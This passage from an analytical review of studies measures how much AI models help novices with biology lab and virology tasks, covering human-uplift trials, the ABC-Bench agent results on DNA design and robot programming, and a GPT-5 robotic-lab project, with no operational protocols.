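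Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Only the novices had models, and they also had ample time, so the result does not show that a novice with a model is better than an expert with one.

The novices often did worse than the models alone. They had access to o3 but finished 16 points below its own 2025 score on the VCT. Most of them tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to do better. People who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The main exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models clearly beat the models alone. But a few participants had found its questions posted online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

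On one long virology task, the models made no detectable difference. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Both groups had received the key scientific paper beforehand, so there was nothing left to search for. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this cancelled the models' advantage, which would mean that much of their value on such tasks lies in finding the right source. (Some models also refused parts of this task, and the participants' instructions lacked a section by mistake.)

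In the two written studies, the odds of success with models were 4.7 times as high for protocols and 4.16 times as high for test questions. In the laboratory trial, they were about 1.8 times as high for cell culture, the trial's best result for models. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed, but it is consistent with *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that predicts models will help more with digital work than at the bench.

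AISI has also run its own laboratory studies. It says that novices with a model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, and the heavy users may have been the most determined participants. In Active Site's trial, heavier use didn't significantly predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the interval is too wide to contradict AISI's finding.

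### Models that write code for a robot

One way to find out whether novices are part of the problem is to test models without them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, meaning they could run software and check their own work before submitting it. One task was to design pieces of DNA that would fit together into a longer sequence. Another was to write a program for a liquid-handling robot, which pipettes automatically, to carry out a routine DNA assembly.

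The human comparison took 175 hours of work across the whole benchmark. The experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished.

| | DNA design | Robot program |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 33% (12 people) | 20% (9 people) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% |
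| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% |

Every model beat the median expert, but on DNA design the median expert scored close to zero. Kimi K2.5 scored 75% and outscored seven of the 12 experts, while a model that scored 76% outscored 11. Four experts must therefore have scored about 75%, and the last must have scored 100%, because even a model with a perfect score didn't outscore that person. Those five scores are enough to produce the mean of 33% for all 12 experts, so the other seven must have scored close to zero. The mean therefore combines five people who could do the task in this form with seven who could not.

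Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have put the experts at a disadvantage. A biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated tool instead of writing a program, and some of the errors were programming errors. The comparison does show that an agent can do this kind of work without an expert. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they gave a version of the design task to novices who could program. The novices averaged 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them.

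Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task in a real laboratory. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the manufacturer's instructions for the assembly kit and photographs of the robot, and told it where the liquids were. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the robot's software rejected a program, the person gave the model the exact error message and changed nothing else. The model usually fixed the error on the first try. All three experiments produced the intended DNA.

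All three attempts succeeded, which is encouraging, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as low as about 30%. The set-up also removed two of the novice's main difficulties. The robot did the pipetting, and its software flagged many mistakes before the experiment began, giving warnings that a person working by hand would not get.

A much larger project of this kind had no comparison group. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed more than 36,000 experiments on making a protein outside living cells. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record. Scientists chose the problem and set limits on how GPT-5 could vary the recipe. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained internet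 access and analysis software and the team switched to better biological materials. The results don't show how much of the gain was due to the model, but they do show that a model can be useful over thousands of real experiments when specialists have defined the problem and machines do the physical work.

### From a good answer to a working experiment

Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the models available in Active Site's trial. As an agent on ABC-Bench, it scored 96% on designing DNA pieces, yet 27 of the 60 novices who requested materials for cloning used the wrong ones. The two tasks aren't identical and not everyone used that model, but much of the difference probably came from how people asked. ABC-Bench gives the agent a precise description of the task, whereas the novices had to work out what information to give the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly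 written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are easy to see.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in cell culture, but their trial could hardly have detected it because nearly all the participants had very little experience.

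Catching mistakes matters most when an experiment involves many decisions, because the chance of at least one error grows with each decision, as it does under exact-match scoring. If a model is right 90% of the time and a procedure depends on ten decisions, someone who follows every suggestion will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

An experienced biologist who notices and fixes four out of five wrong suggestions would be right 98% of the time at each decision, and would get through with probability

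0.98¹⁰ = 82%

The model's test score is the same in both cases. Novices can try again, as they could in the trial, but that only helps if they find out which decision was wrong. Zhang and colleagues' participants judged this poorly. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

The trial's evidence on manual skill, the most obvious obstacle, is mixed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any model, probably because a video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like. But cell culture, which biologists usually learn by watching someone, was far easier for novices than Active Site had expected, and more than half the internet group managed it. The models did worst on the task that involved the most planning on paper. These results don't fit a simple division in which models supply the knowledge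 and people lack only manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable for cloning, where many people failed before reaching the bench. Better answers would help less for the 17 people who had a workable plan and still failed, unless the models also became better at diagnosing what went wrong.

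Trials of this kind go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to an essay by one of its authors, published by the research organisation METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT, and took a team of four more than a year. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model between trials.
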